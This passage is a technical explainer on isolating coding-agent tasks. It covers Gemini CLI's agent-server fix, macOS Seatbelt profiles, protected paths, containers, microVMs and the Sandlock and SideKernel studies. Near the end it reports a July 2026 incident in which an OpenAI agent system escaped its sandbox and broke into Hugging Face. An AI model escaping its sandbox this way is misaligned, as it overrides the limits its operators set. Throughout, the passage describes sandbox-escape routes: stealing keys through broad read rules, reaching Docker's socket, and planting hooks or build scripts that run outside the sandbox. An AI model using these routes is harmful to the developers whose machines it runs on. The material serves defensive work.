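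Passing an object to every function means changing a lot of code, which Claude Code avoids for the current folder. Huang, a commentator who quotes its source code, describes storage that attaches a folder to one agent's chain of function calls. Every function in that chain looks up the current folder there, so agents working in parallel do not overwrite each other's values. Functions outside any such chain get the folder shared by the whole process. If a developer forgets to set up the chain for some code, that code uses the shared folder without reporting an error.

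Codex has a component that starts programs for a client. According to the documentation page *exec server*, each request to start a program includes the folder and the environment variables, so the component doesn't rely on shared state for the folder. When the client's connection closes, the component ends any of that client's programs still running, so they cannot continue into another client's session.

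Another solution is to run a separate agent process for each project. The Zed editor's developers had hoped to share one global agent process and stopped setting its folder, but this failed for projects on remote machines. Brandt's change to Zed's code, *acp*, went back to starting agent processes in the project's own folder. The reason was practical and unrelated to security, but a server that starts in one project's folder and serves only that project has fewer chances to confuse it with another.

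### The July 2026 repair to Gemini CLI's agent server

Google released Gemini CLI 0.53.0 on 28 July 2026. The release notes say it "enforced workspace trust and task isolation in the A2A server", but do not explain how. The title of the underlying change, pull request 28470 by luisfelipe-alt, gives the purpose as "to prevent RCE".

The title shows that the developer regarded the missing enforcement as a way for an outsider to run code, not just a cause of muddled sessions. It also treats trust and isolation as parts of one problem. They are connected in the `payroll` example, where the developer's trust decision was correct but the server applied it to the wrong folder.

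That example is invented, however, and Google's server may have failed differently. It might have based its trust decision on the folder where it started and then let tasks open other folders, or it might have loaded a folder's variables before checking trust. The public notes are compatible with any of these. They also leave open whether the repaired server creates a configuration object for each task, starts a separate process, or refuses some combinations of folders.

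Operators can tell from the version number whether they have the fix. Releasebot lists the pull request under version 0.55.1, from mid-August, but it is under 0.53.0 in Google's notes. Anyone running an earlier version of the agent server should assume the protection is missing.

### Isolation between customers

A tenant is a customer, or a group of users, whose data and work a service must keep apart from everyone else's. The users of a single-tenant server trust one another, but those of a multi-tenant server may not. Tenant isolation requires the server to check who is asking for a task, while task isolation requires it to use that task's own state when running it. A server can do either without the other. For example, it might refuse to show one customer another's tasks but still keep a single approval mode for every task.

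The opencode-a2a project puts an A2A server in front of the coding agent OpenCode and does not separate tenants within a running instance. Intelligent-Internet's *Security Policy* for the project defines each instance and its OpenCode process as a single-tenant boundary. Callers need a token, but by default they all share the same workspace and environment. The policy also warns that prompt injection may expose the model provider's keys, because the OpenCode process uses them.

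If tenants do not trust one another, Intelligent-Internet tells operators to run separate copies of the server with different Linux users, workspace folders, credentials and ports. This takes more work than adding a second tenant to an existing server, but the operator does not have to rely on every function in the server to check which tenant it is serving.

Other developers want one server for many tenants, and they have to write the checks themselves. The A2A Project publishes a2a-dotnet, a library for building A2A servers in Microsoft's .NET. According to the project's *Security Guide*, the library does not authenticate or authorize callers or tie task identifiers to them, so the application has to.

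Suppose two companies share a server, and an employee of the second finds one of the first company's task identifiers in a log file. The employee logs in with a valid account and requests that task. If the server checks only that the account is valid and the task exists, it returns the task's history. The employee could also cancel the task or subscribe to its live output. A2A also lets clients register a web address for notifications, so the employee might register their own and receive the task's future updates.

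To prevent this, the guide requires the application to store an owner with every task and compare it with the caller on each of these operations. Omitting the check from even one operation leaves a gap. The guide also recommends random identifiers so that outsiders cannot guess them, though they can still appear in logs or error messages.

Contexts need the same check, because a caller who is not allowed to read a task should not be able to see its conversation by joining its context.

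The server must also get the tenant's identity from a reliable source. The A2A Project tells developers to derive it from the authenticated account and never from fields the client fills in. According to ADK-Rust's *mcp-a2a 1.1.0*, every A2A message in the enterprise version of this agent-building toolkit has headers that name the tenant, workspace and environment. These headers can be safe if a gateway discards any that the client supplied and writes its own after authenticating the caller. If the server accepts them directly from clients, a caller can claim to belong to another company by changing the tenant header.

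Single-tenant servers still need task isolation. In the `payroll` example, the server had only one customer, and the attacker, who wrote a repository, never contacted the server. An ownership check would have passed because both tasks belonged to the developer.

### What each level of separation leaves shared

Operators can separate tasks inside the server's code, on disk, or with the help of the operating system. The table compares six common levels.

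| Level | What each task has to itself | What tasks still share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration object per task | Folder setting, trust decision, approval mode, loaded settings | Process memory, environment variables, credentials, all files |
| Git worktree | A working copy of the code and usually a branch | The repository's history, its Git configuration and hooks, and everything outside the working copy |
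| Process | Memory, current folder, environment variables | The user's files, saved approvals and stored credentials |
| Operating-system user | Private files and control over its own processes | The kernel, the local network, and files open to all users |
| Container | Its own view of files and processes, usually also of the network | The kernel, and any folder or credential the operator passes in |
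| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and virtual disk | The physical machine, the software that manages it, and any folder or credential the operator passes in |

Operators often combine these levels. For example, a server can give each task its own configuration object and worktree, and run each customer's copy under a different user. Containers and virtual machines differ in strength, overhead and what they share.

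A Git worktree is an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. Gemini CLI has supported worktrees for parallel sessions since version 0.36.0. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts*, documentation for a program that coordinates agents, describes a separate worktree for each task that arrives from another agent. Two agents can then edit the same source file without overwriting each other's work.

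A worktree only determines where a task's copy of the code is, so it is not a security boundary. A command that runs there has the same rights as any other command from that user, so it can open a neighboring worktree or the user's home folder by giving the path. Worktrees of one repository also share Git configuration and hooks by default, so if one task changes a hook, Git may run the changed hook when another task commits. Bernstein checks the signature and issuer of the sending agent's card before accepting a task, but this does not limit what the task's commands can reach.

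One task can affect another through files even when the server keeps their internal state fully separate. For example, a task may write a settings file that the server loads when the next task opens the same folder. Partly for this reason, NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are. It notes that hooks and local MCP configurations often run outside the sandbox, so a file written by a sandboxed task could later start a program outside it.

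A configuration object per task therefore protects mainly against the server's own mistakes. It prevents the server from applying `payroll`'s approval mode to `contrib`, but doesn't restrict a hostile test suite the server has already started. Running each task in its own process prevents more accidents, since neither task can change the other's variables by mistake. But if both tasks run as the same user, a hostile program in one can usually read the other's files and stop its processes. If each task runs as a separate user, the operating system blocks most of this.

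Containers and virtual machines separate tasks only as far as the operator's setup allows. Gemini CLI 0.60.0 isolated the settings directory in its sandbox containers, which suggests earlier versions exposed a shared one. Shared credentials can also undo the separation. If two virtual machines hold the same key to a company's code repositories, a hostile program in either one can change the code the other will download.

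## Deny-by-default rules and the macOS Seatbelt sandbox

The operating system can still restrict a test suite after the agent has started it. On a Mac, the lightest way to do this is Seatbelt, a kernel facility that restricts a process according to a list of rules called a profile. The process still runs as the same user and works on the same files, but the kernel refuses some of its requests.

Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code can all use Seatbelt, which Chromium has used since long before coding agents existed. The profiles these programs use differ a great deal, and so does the protection they give.

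### How Seatbelt confines a process

Suppose an agent is about to run the tests of `payroll`, the developer's own project. Someone has already written a profile, a text file whose name usually ends in `.sb`. The agent runs the test command through `sandbox-exec`, a small program that comes with macOS. It passes `sandbox-exec` the profile, the command and any values the profile needs, such as the location of the workspace.

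`sandbox-exec` applies the profile to its own process and then replaces itself with the test command. The restriction stays on the process, so the tests are confined from the start. Whenever they try to open a file, start a program or connect to a server, the kernel checks the request against the profile. Any request the profile doesn't allow fails, typically with the error "Operation not permitted".

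Tests usually start other programs, such as shells and compilers. A profile covers a process and its children, according to Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*, so the kernel checks these programs' requests against the same rules. This is a big advantage over checking the text of a command, because you can't tell from `npm test` what the test script will start.

A process can keep using files that are already open, even if the profile would now refuse to open them. Chromium relies on this gap because its processes often open what they need and then confine themselves. Agent developers therefore have to be careful about which open files and connections a command inherits from the agent.

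### A nine-line profile

This profile denies by default, allows the tests to read any file, and allows them to write only in the workspace and to one special file:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))
(allow file-write-data (literal "/dev/null"))
(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec)
(allow sysctl-read)
(allow signal (target self))
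```

- `(version 1)` gives the version of the profile language.
- `(deny default)` refuses every request that no other line allows.
- `(allow file-read*)` permits reading any file that the user could read anyway. The asterisk includes related operations, such as looking up a file's size.
- `(allow file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))` permits creating, changing and deleting files in one folder and everything below it. The caller supplies the value of `WORKSPACE`, so the same profile works for every project.
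- `(allow file-write-data (literal "/dev/null"))` permits writing to a special file that discards whatever it receives. Many programs send unwanted output there.
- `(allow process-fork)` lets a process make a copy of itself.
- `(allow process-exec)` lets a process run another program. A shell needs both this and the previous line to start a command.
- `(allow sysctl-read)` permits reading facts about the system, such as the number of processor cores.
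- `(allow signal (target self))` lets a process send signals to itself, for example to abort after an error. A test runner that stops its own worker processes would need a wider rule.

The agent could apply the profile with `sandbox-exec -D WORKSPACE=/Users/ana/payroll -f workspace.sb npm test`. The tests could then read the source code and save their results in `payroll`, but they couldn't change files elsewhere in the home folder. They also couldn't connect to the network, because no line in the profile allows it.

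The rule has to use a folder's real path, because some paths on macOS are symbolic links to folders stored elsewhere, and the kernel applies the rule to the folder at the end of the link. Gemini CLI therefore resolves the path before passing it on, according to the code in its 2025 change *restricted networking for all sandboxing methods, new seatbelt profiles, updated docs*.

The weakest line is `(allow file-read*)`, because it lets the tests read the user's private keys as well as the source code. The *seatbelt sandboxer* guide from the security firm Trail of Bits recommends narrower rules that let programs read metadata, such as file sizes, everywhere but file contents only in listed folders.

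### A request that the author did not foresee

A profile can also start from the opposite assumption:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))
(deny network*)
```

This profile allows any request that no rule denies. Later rules make exceptions to earlier ones, so the tests can still write in the workspace. A check of only file access and network connections would show almost no difference between the two profiles.

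Suppose a package used by the tests tries to read the developer's appointments through the macOS calendar service. It looks up the service by name and sends it a message, which is neither a file write nor a network connection. Whoever wrote the two profiles never thought about such lookups.

The kernel refuses the lookup under the profile that opens with `(deny default)` because no line allows it. The profile that opens with `(allow default)` has no line forbidding the lookup, so it succeeds. macOS may still show the developer a prompt through its separate privacy controls before the package gets any calendar data, but the sandbox has not blocked the request. Lookups of any service that Apple adds in a later version of macOS would have the same results. Denying by default follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults and blocks requests that nobody anticipated.

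Deny-by-default rules also block harmless requests. In 2025, a contributor to Codex found that Python programs crashed in its sandbox if they split their work among several processes. These programs needed a semaphore, a kind of lock that processes share, and the profile had no rule allowing it. macOS apparently treated opening the lock as a disk write, even though this created no file. Adding one line to the profile solved the problem. The contributor had asked ChatGPT whether the change was safe, and also asked the maintainers to review it closely.

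Chromium's developers expect such failures and use them to write profiles. They start by denying everything, run the program, and log each request that the kernel refuses. For each refused request, they can add a rule allowing it, have the browser's main process do the job for the confined process, or change the program so it stops making the request. An agent's developers can usually only add a rule, because the programs that fail belong to other people.

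Users can also loosen the sandbox themselves. For "Operation not permitted" errors, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* suggests trying a more permissive profile or giving the sandbox access to more folders. It also describes a more cautious option, sandbox expansion, in which Gemini CLI asks the user to grant extra permissions to one command for a single run, after which the usual restrictions apply again.

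`(deny default)` does not cover every request. Apple uses it in the profile for WebKit's web process, which handles web pages in Safari. According to a comment in that profile, macOS still allows requests for information about processes unless a rule denies them, so the profile denies them by name. To be sure that a profile refuses a particular request, its author has to test that request.

### What Gemini CLI's profiles allow

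`(deny default)` applies only when no other rule does, so a profile can start with it and still allow a great deal. For example, Google describes Gemini CLI's default profile, `permissive-open`, as denying operations by default and confining writes to the project folder, while allowing broad file reads and network access.

If an injected instruction makes the agent run a hostile command under this default profile, the command cannot delete the user's documents. But it can probably read a private key in the home folder and send it to a server, because the profile allows file reads and outbound connections.

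Gemini CLI has six built-in profiles, and the user picks one with the variable `SEATBELT_PROFILE`.

| Profile | Reads | Writes | Outbound network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `permissive-open` (default) | Broad | Mainly the project folder | Allowed |
| `permissive-proxied` | Broad | Mainly the project folder | Only through a proxy |
| `restrictive-open` | Broad | Mainly the project folder | Allowed |
| `restrictive-proxied` | Broad | Mainly the project folder | Only through a proxy |
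| `strict-open` | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed |
| `strict-proxied` | Restricted | Restricted | Only through a proxy |

The table gives broad reads for the restrictive profiles because their 2025 text allowed reading files anywhere on the machine, and Google's current descriptions mention read restrictions only for the strict profiles. In 2025 the restrictive profiles also had the same list of writable folders as the permissive ones, so choosing `restrictive-open` would have given a user's private keys no extra protection. The restrictive profiles were stricter about other kinds of request. For instance, they allowed programs to look up only one system service, which is used to list running processes. Google added the strict profiles in version 0.30.0, in February 2026.

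The proxied profiles allow connections only to a proxy, a program on the same machine that forwards the traffic it accepts. The user has to supply the proxy. Gemini CLI came with a minimal example that accepted connections to only one website. A proxy that forwards everything would make these profiles little safer than the open ones.

Until at least February 2026, Gemini CLI also had "closed" profiles, which blocked all outbound network access. Google's current list omits them, probably because they were of little use. When Gemini CLI uses one of these profiles, it starts a second copy of itself inside the sandbox, and that copy needs the network to reach Google's model. This may also be why the default profile allows network access. Google now also offers tool sandboxing, which confines individual tool runs instead of the whole program. In principle, a shell command can then have tighter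 rules than the agent that started it.

Users can also write their own profile, which Gemini CLI looks for in the project's `.gemini/` folder, and select it in a `.env` file. A repository can contain both files, so if a user trusts a stranger's repository, its author may be able to set the sandbox rules for their own code, and those rules could allow everything. An operator can avoid this by choosing a built-in profile, making that choice outside the repository, and ensuring the folder's variables cannot override it.

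### Did the July 2026 release change the rules?

Gemini CLI version 0.53.0, which fixed the agent server, also included pull request 28424 by ompatel-aiml. Releasebot gives its title as "align macOS permissive Seatbelt profiles with deny-default model", and Google's summary is worded similarly.

Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini CLI 0.53.0* (2026) instead reports only a change to the documentation, which "now" accurately describes the default profile as denying by default. If that is right, the profile already denied by default before the release and the old documentation was wrong.

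The history of the profiles makes this unlikely. When the project added Seatbelt on 7 May 2025, it included a default profile that "only restricts writes" and another that was "deny-by-default", according to the commit message in Gemini CLI (2025). Later that year the project renamed the default profile `permissive-open` and created two variants of it, `permissive-closed` and `permissive-proxied`, which both began with `(allow default)`. An older version of the Gemini CLI guide also described `permissive-open` as allowing most operations other than writes outside the project.

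File sizes suggest that this was still the case in early 2026. An automated report on a pull request from 5 February 2026 lists `permissive-open` at 890 bytes and `restrictive-open` at 3.36 kilobytes. The difference is consistent with the 2025 text, in which much of the restrictive profile was a list of about forty system values that programs could read. A profile that allows everything by default does not need such a list. The sizes alone are weak evidence, however, because a deny-by-default profile can also be short, as the nine-line example shows.

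So the pull request very probably changed the rules, and Google updated the documentation to match. Its title begins with "refactor", which may have contributed to the confusion because developers normally use that label for changes that leave a program's behavior the same. The main limits stayed the same, since the default profile still confines writes and allows broad reads and network access. The change affected how the sandbox handles requests that the profile does not mention, such as the lookup of the calendar service.

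The release notes don't list what else the new profile allows, so it is unclear how much safer the change made users. It did nothing to prevent the theft of private keys, because that needs only file reads and a network connection.

### Allowances that turned out to be too wide

Denying by default does not help when a rule allows too much. Google narrowed several such rules in the summer of 2026.

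Both the permissive and the restrictive profiles of 2025 let confined programs change `~/.gitconfig`, the file that holds a user's global Git settings. These settings can name programs for Git to run, and Git applies them in every repository, so a confined command could have made code run later outside the sandbox. ompatel-aiml made the file read-only a few weeks before the July release. Releasebot lists the change between test builds dated 25 June and 7 July. Git can still read the user's name and email address from the file, which it needs for commits.

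In version 0.58.0, at the start of September, Google blocked access to the sockets of Docker and similar container programs. Each program's background service runs outside the sandbox and accepts commands through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. A sandboxed process that can reach the socket may be able to make the service start a container with access to the user's folders, and Seatbelt does not restrict what the service then does.

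The July switch to deny by default would probably not have prevented this. The profile language treats a connection to a local socket as outbound network traffic. Chromium's shared profile, for example, uses a `network-outbound` rule to let processes reach two system log sockets. A rule that allows all outbound traffic, like the one in `permissive-open` intended for internet connections, would therefore also allow connections to Docker's socket. Google's fix covers both the sockets and the container programs.

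Version 0.60.0 isolated the temporary folder two weeks later. Agent Safehouse's *Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026), a reading of Gemini CLI's source code from February, found that the program passed the system temporary folder to the profile, which allowed writes there. Other programs also keep working files there. For instance, Gemini CLI's companion for code editors used the folder for a file identifying its local server's port. The release note does not explain the fix, but the simplest would be to give each sandbox its own temporary folder. Version 0.61.0 included further work on file-system boundaries.

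Each of these allowances probably had an ordinary purpose. Developers use Git and Docker all the time, and many programs fail if they cannot write temporary files. But an overly wide rule causes no errors, so the problem remains until somebody looks for ways to misuse it. The Git settings, for example, stayed writable for about a year. Users do complain when a rule is so narrow that it crashes their programs, as happened with Python in Codex. A profile that developers change only in response to bug reports will therefore tend to get wider.

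Chromium's developers make later reviews easier by attaching comments or bug numbers to many rules in the text that all their profiles share, first written in 2017. Next to the rule that allows reading the system's password file, for example, they explain that the file no longer contains password hashes. They also deny one service by name, although `(deny default)` already covers it, so that they can explain in a comment why processes should not have access to it. Another developer can then check whether a reason still holds before changing the rule.

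### How Codex, Claude Code and Chromium use Seatbelt

Because the Codex sandbox covers only shell commands, it can cut them off from the network while the agent stays connected to OpenAI's model. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that these commands had no outgoing network access by default and could write only to folders that the user had approved. A hostile command could still read a private key if the sandbox profile allowed it, but it could not send the key anywhere directly.

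According to the documentation in Codex's *add seatbelt permission files*, the profile also keeps the workspace's `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only, even where it allows writes around them, so a confined command cannot change the repository's Git hooks or the agent's project settings. Separate options control access to other parts of macOS, such as the calendar service. A user can let commands automate any application or only those on a list.

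Users who want to protect secrets can also restrict reads. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows reads of the minimal system paths that common developer tools need, and writes in the workspace. It denies all access to the workspace's `.env` files, which often contain passwords and API keys, and limits network connections to a list of domains.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers shell commands and everything they start. It lets them write in the current folder and its subfolders, and read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the sandbox is off by default, so users who haven't turned it on depend on Claude Code's permission rules alone. Gemini CLI users also have to turn on the sandbox that confines the whole program.

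The three agents' developers evidently consider broad read access an acceptable compromise, at least in some configurations. Agent Safehouse, which publishes stricter Seatbelt profiles for coding agents, does not. Its *default assumptions* deny general access to the home folder and to the private keys in it, and allow broad reading only as an option labelled a "high-risk convenience mode".

The stricter rules are harder to maintain because developers keep many of their tools in the home folder. In the Codex contributor's error report, Python was installed there too, so it would not have started under a profile that refused all reads in that folder. Whoever writes such a profile has to find and list every folder that holds a tool. This is probably worth the effort for anyone who keeps valuable keys on the same machine, though they could instead keep the keys somewhere else.

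Chromium's sandbox is much stricter than any of the agents'. Under its shared profile, a confined process can run only its own program, read a few named preference files in the home folder and connect to the two log sockets. Chromium then gives each kind of process whatever else it needs. It can be this strict because its developers write the confined programs themselves and know what they do.

Gemini CLI's restrictive profiles use a list of readable system values copied from Chromium, which a comment cites as the source. But they also allow confined processes to run any program and read any file, because an agent's shell has to work with compilers, package managers and scripts that nobody can list in advance. Although Chromium's profile also opens with `(deny default)`, Gemini CLI's profiles leave a hostile program much more freedom.

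### A deprecated command that still works

Apple's manual page for `sandbox-exec` marks the command as deprecated, so Apple may remove it, and recommends App Sandbox instead. App Sandbox is a poor replacement for agents because it is meant for packaged applications whose developers declare in advance what the application may do. An agent has to confine whatever command the model generates, in a folder the user picks at run time.

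The command still works, and agent developers continue to build on it. Google lists it as Gemini CLI's built-in sandboxing method for macOS. In April 2026, Google extended Seatbelt to subagents, the helper agents that Gemini CLI starts for parts of a job, and in September it was still improving the Seatbelt profiles.

Apple could remove the `sandbox-exec` command more easily than the kernel facility beneath it, since Apple's own WebKit profile uses the same rule language. Chromium compiles its profile without `sandbox-exec` and sends the result to each new process, which applies it before starting work. Agents could do the same if Apple removed the command, but they would then rely on functions that Apple does not document for outside developers.

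Updates to macOS are a more immediate problem, because they can break a profile without removing anything. Chromium has a workaround for a bug in macOS 11 and 12 that made the sandbox wrongly deny access to some paths, and extra rules for system folders that it needs only from macOS 13 onward. A profile that denies by default usually fails safely in such cases, since programs stop working until somebody adds the missing rule. But a developer whose builds fail after an update may turn the sandbox off instead of waiting for that rule.

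## What a process sandbox leaves open, and what containers and virtual machines add

A Seatbelt profile that works as intended can still leave a hostile program three ways around it. The program shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, it may be able to get an unconfined program to act on its behalf, and it can write files that a program outside the sandbox later runs or takes as instructions. Containers and virtual machines reduce the first risk to different degrees, and the second if the whole agent runs inside them. The third depends mainly on which folders they share with the host.

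### The shared kernel

A confined program makes requests to the kernel through system calls. The kernel has to examine each call, even one the profile refuses, and the code that does this may contain errors. A program that exploits such an error could take over the kernel. Since the kernel enforces the profile, the profile would then offer no protection.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists Seatbelt, Windows AppContainer, the Linux tool Bubblewrap and Docker containers as sandboxes that share the host's kernel. Coding agents run arbitrary code by design, so an attacker who controls that code can use it to attack the kernel directly.

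A narrow profile helps because the kernel never runs the code that would have carried out a refused request, but it is hard to say how much it helps. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but doesn't rank Seatbelt against them, because the ranking depends on which attacks are considered and needs its own study.

The agent itself may also be the attacker. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which an agent system at OpenAI exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an agent could presumably also look for kernel flaws.

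### Unconfined helpers

A hostile program can escape a sandbox without a kernel flaw if a program outside will carry out its requests. The best-known example is Docker's background service, which Gemini CLI blocked access to in September. Anthropic warns that allowing access to Docker's socket in Claude Code's sandbox settings effectively gives access to the host. OpenAI calls the equivalent Codex setting an escape hatch and advises using it sparingly.

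Blocking these connections can also stop commands that users need. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works inside WSL2, a Linux environment that starts Windows programs by sending requests to the host through a socket. The sandbox blocks that socket, so confined commands cannot start Windows programs. According to Anthropic, a user who needs one has to run that command outside the sandbox.

Many unconfined helpers belong to the agent itself. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but hooks, local MCP servers, language servers and the command that fills in the status line run with the user's full access, according to Anthropic. Claude Code's own file and web tools follow its permission rules instead of the sandbox's. If a user blocks the sandbox from reading a folder, shell commands can't open its files, but the file-reading tool still can.

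Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in their four OpenClaw-style assistants: the checks on file access run with the same privileges as the code that processes outside input. An attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the checks. Some developers avoid this by placing an existing agent inside a separate secure runtime, because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole code editor and everything it starts, and Anthropic suggests running the Claude Code process itself in a container or virtual machine.

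Even when an agent runs in a virtual machine, some of its tools can run outside it. Docker Sandboxes, a product that gives each agent its own small virtual machine, can connect the agent to local MCP servers through a gateway. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, these servers run on the host, and any that start containers use the host's Docker service.

The product also gives the virtual machine access to the developer's SSH agent by default. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a program that holds the developer's private keys and uses them to prove the developer's identity to other machines and code repositories. The keys stay on the host, so a hostile program in the virtual machine can't copy them, but it can use the SSH agent to authenticate or sign data for as long as the connection lasts.

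### Files written inside and used outside

Suppose the tests of `payroll` run under a strict profile that allows writes only in the workspace. A hostile package changes the project's build script, which the profile permits. When the developer later builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full rights. The sandbox enforced every rule, but it could not control what other programs did with the file afterwards.

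In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security reported that several leading coding agents had this weakness (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

Developers trigger many such files without meaning to run anything. Git runs hooks when they commit, an editor may run a project's tasks when they open its folder, and a build service reads its configuration when they push. A changed Git hook is particularly easy to miss because it sits inside the `.git` folder, which `git diff` doesn't show.

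NVIDIA's guidance lists three mandatory controls against prompt injection: limiting network connections to known destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files even inside the workspace. A person may approve most other exceptions one operation at a time, but NVIDIA wants the agent to have no way to request approval for changes to configuration files. It says users should edit these files by hand. One careless approval could do a lot of damage, because a hostile hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

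Codex applies part of this by keeping `.git` and `.codex` read-only. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls such folders protected paths and also lists `.agents`. In a Git worktree, `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere. Codex protects both, because a command could otherwise leave the file unchanged and edit the hooks it leads to.

The protection interferes with ordinary work because Git has to write to `.git` to record a commit. By default, `git commit` fails and Codex has to ask for permission, according to the documentation in *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*. This is a minor nuisance for someone at the screen, but an operator who wants an unattended agent to commit its work has to find another way to do it.

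Protected paths work best for files that an agent rarely needs to change. They can't cover build scripts or package definitions, because the agent often has to edit those. They also reverse the deny-by-default rule, since every file in the workspace is writable unless someone has listed it. A new editor's settings folder therefore has no protection until someone adds it to the list. OpenAI's example of a custom profile manually adds `.devcontainer`, which holds settings for development containers. For files that aren't protected, OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive, which in practice means reading them before use.

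### Four places to put the boundary

Process rules such as Seatbelt's block some of a program's requests but leave it in its normal environment. A container gives its processes a separate set of system files, so private keys in the developer's home folder are absent unless the operator passes them in. The container still uses the host's kernel.

Macs are an exception. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so programs such as Docker Desktop run them inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel with each other, not with macOS.

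Agents that need to start containers themselves can have trouble running inside one. Codex's Linux sandbox may also fail inside a container if the container's configuration blocks kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI tells users to turn the sandbox off and rely on the container for isolation. A malicious project can then send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

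gVisor, a Google project, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. This user-space kernel is an ordinary program that receives the confined program's system calls and handles them itself, with limited help from the host's kernel. An attacker has to get through gVisor first. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but regards its guarantees as potentially weaker than those of a virtual machine. Because gVisor reimplements much of Linux, programs that depend on fine details of the original may run slowly or fail.

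A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down Linux kernel and few virtual devices. A hostile program that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. It needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Amazon uses Firecracker, a microVM system, to run customers' code in its cloud.

The start-up times below are approximate figures for Linux from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Wang and Zheng describe measurements only for Docker and their own tool, Sandlock, so the other figures are a rough guide.

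| Boundary | What the agent's code shares with the host | Start-up time | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The kernel, and every file and service the rules allow | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (Bubblewrap) | Programs that make a harmless request the rules don't allow |
| Container | The kernel, and any folder or socket the operator passes in | 300 ms (Docker) | Agents that start containers, and sandboxes inside the container |
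| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, but only through gVisor | 200 ms (gVisor) | Build tools that depend on details of Linux |
| MicroVM | The physical machine, and any folder or credential the operator passes in | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Tools that exist only on the host, and native Mac applications |

Firecracker starts faster than Docker in this comparison, even though it provides the stronger boundary. Start-up time hardly matters if one virtual machine lasts for a whole task, but an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so the delays add up if every command gets a new sandbox. NVIDIA notes that virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

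### Sandlock: fixed rules and decisions at run time

A sandbox usually gets its rules before the command starts, when nobody knows exactly what the command will do. Suppose an agent runs one command that installs a project's packages and then runs its tests. Only the installation needs the network, but a fixed set of rules has to cover both steps, so the tests get network access too.

Sandlock, a Linux sandbox written for this kind of work, uses two kernel facilities to enforce every rule that can be decided in advance, such as which folders are writable. Landlock restricts files and network ports, and seccomp filters system calls. A supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox, handles decisions that depend on events. The kernel pauses the relevant system call until the supervisor responds. For example, the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when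 the test runner starts.

Wang and Zheng warn against treating a command's name as a boundary, since hostile code can rename a tool or contain its own copy of it. The name only signals that a new phase has begun, and withdrawing access provides the protection.

The supervisor also has to prevent a race, since a program could submit one network address for checking and substitute another before the kernel acts. Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself from that copy. When checking a new program's arguments, it freezes every process that could alter them. If it can't freeze them all, it rejects the call.

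Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Over 20 runs of a command that prints text, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the median run time, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. In five runs of the Redis database with 100,000 requests each, throughput under Sandlock was within normal variation of an unconfined run, while under Docker it was about 76 percent of the unconfined rate. The supervisor's network checks added about 35 microseconds to a short exchange of messages, which is negligible next to a call to an AI model.

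Ten further checks tested actions such as reading a forbidden file, connecting to an unlisted server and starting too many processes, and Sandlock allowed or refused each one as its policy required. This is evidence that the rules work as written, but the study excluded kernel flaws and nobody tried to break out of the sandbox. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which develops Sandlock. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM to separate customers who may attack one another.

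Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes by redirecting writes to a separate layer. When the command ends, the user can inspect, apply or discard the changes. This addresses the risk of changed files being used outside the sandbox more directly than a stronger kernel boundary would, provided that somebody reviews the changes before applying them.

The hosted version of OpenAI's Codex runs in containers and splits the work into two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Switching at a fixed point is simpler than watching for a test runner, but an offline agent that finds a package missing partway through can't download it.

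### SideKernel and the people who use no sandbox

Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to know why developers on Macs don't sandbox their agents, and built a microVM called SideKernel to remove some of the obstacles. The work began with an informal survey of 80 people, recruited through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. Of these, 68 used coding agents:

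- 26 (38.2 percent) currently used an isolation environment for them.
- 7 (10.3 percent) had used one and stopped.
- 35 (51.5 percent) had never used one.

Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 said they had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven said the sandbox built into their agent was sufficient, so some of those who reported never using an isolation environment may have had Seatbelt or something similar running. Counting all seven as current users would bring the share of current users to just under half.

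Other facts point the opposite way. A third of the agent users worked in security, and Prasakis expects developers in general to use sandboxes less. Of the 68 agent users, 59 used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The sample is too small and unusual for a precise estimate, but it suggests that many people run agents with nothing isolating their files from the model's commands.

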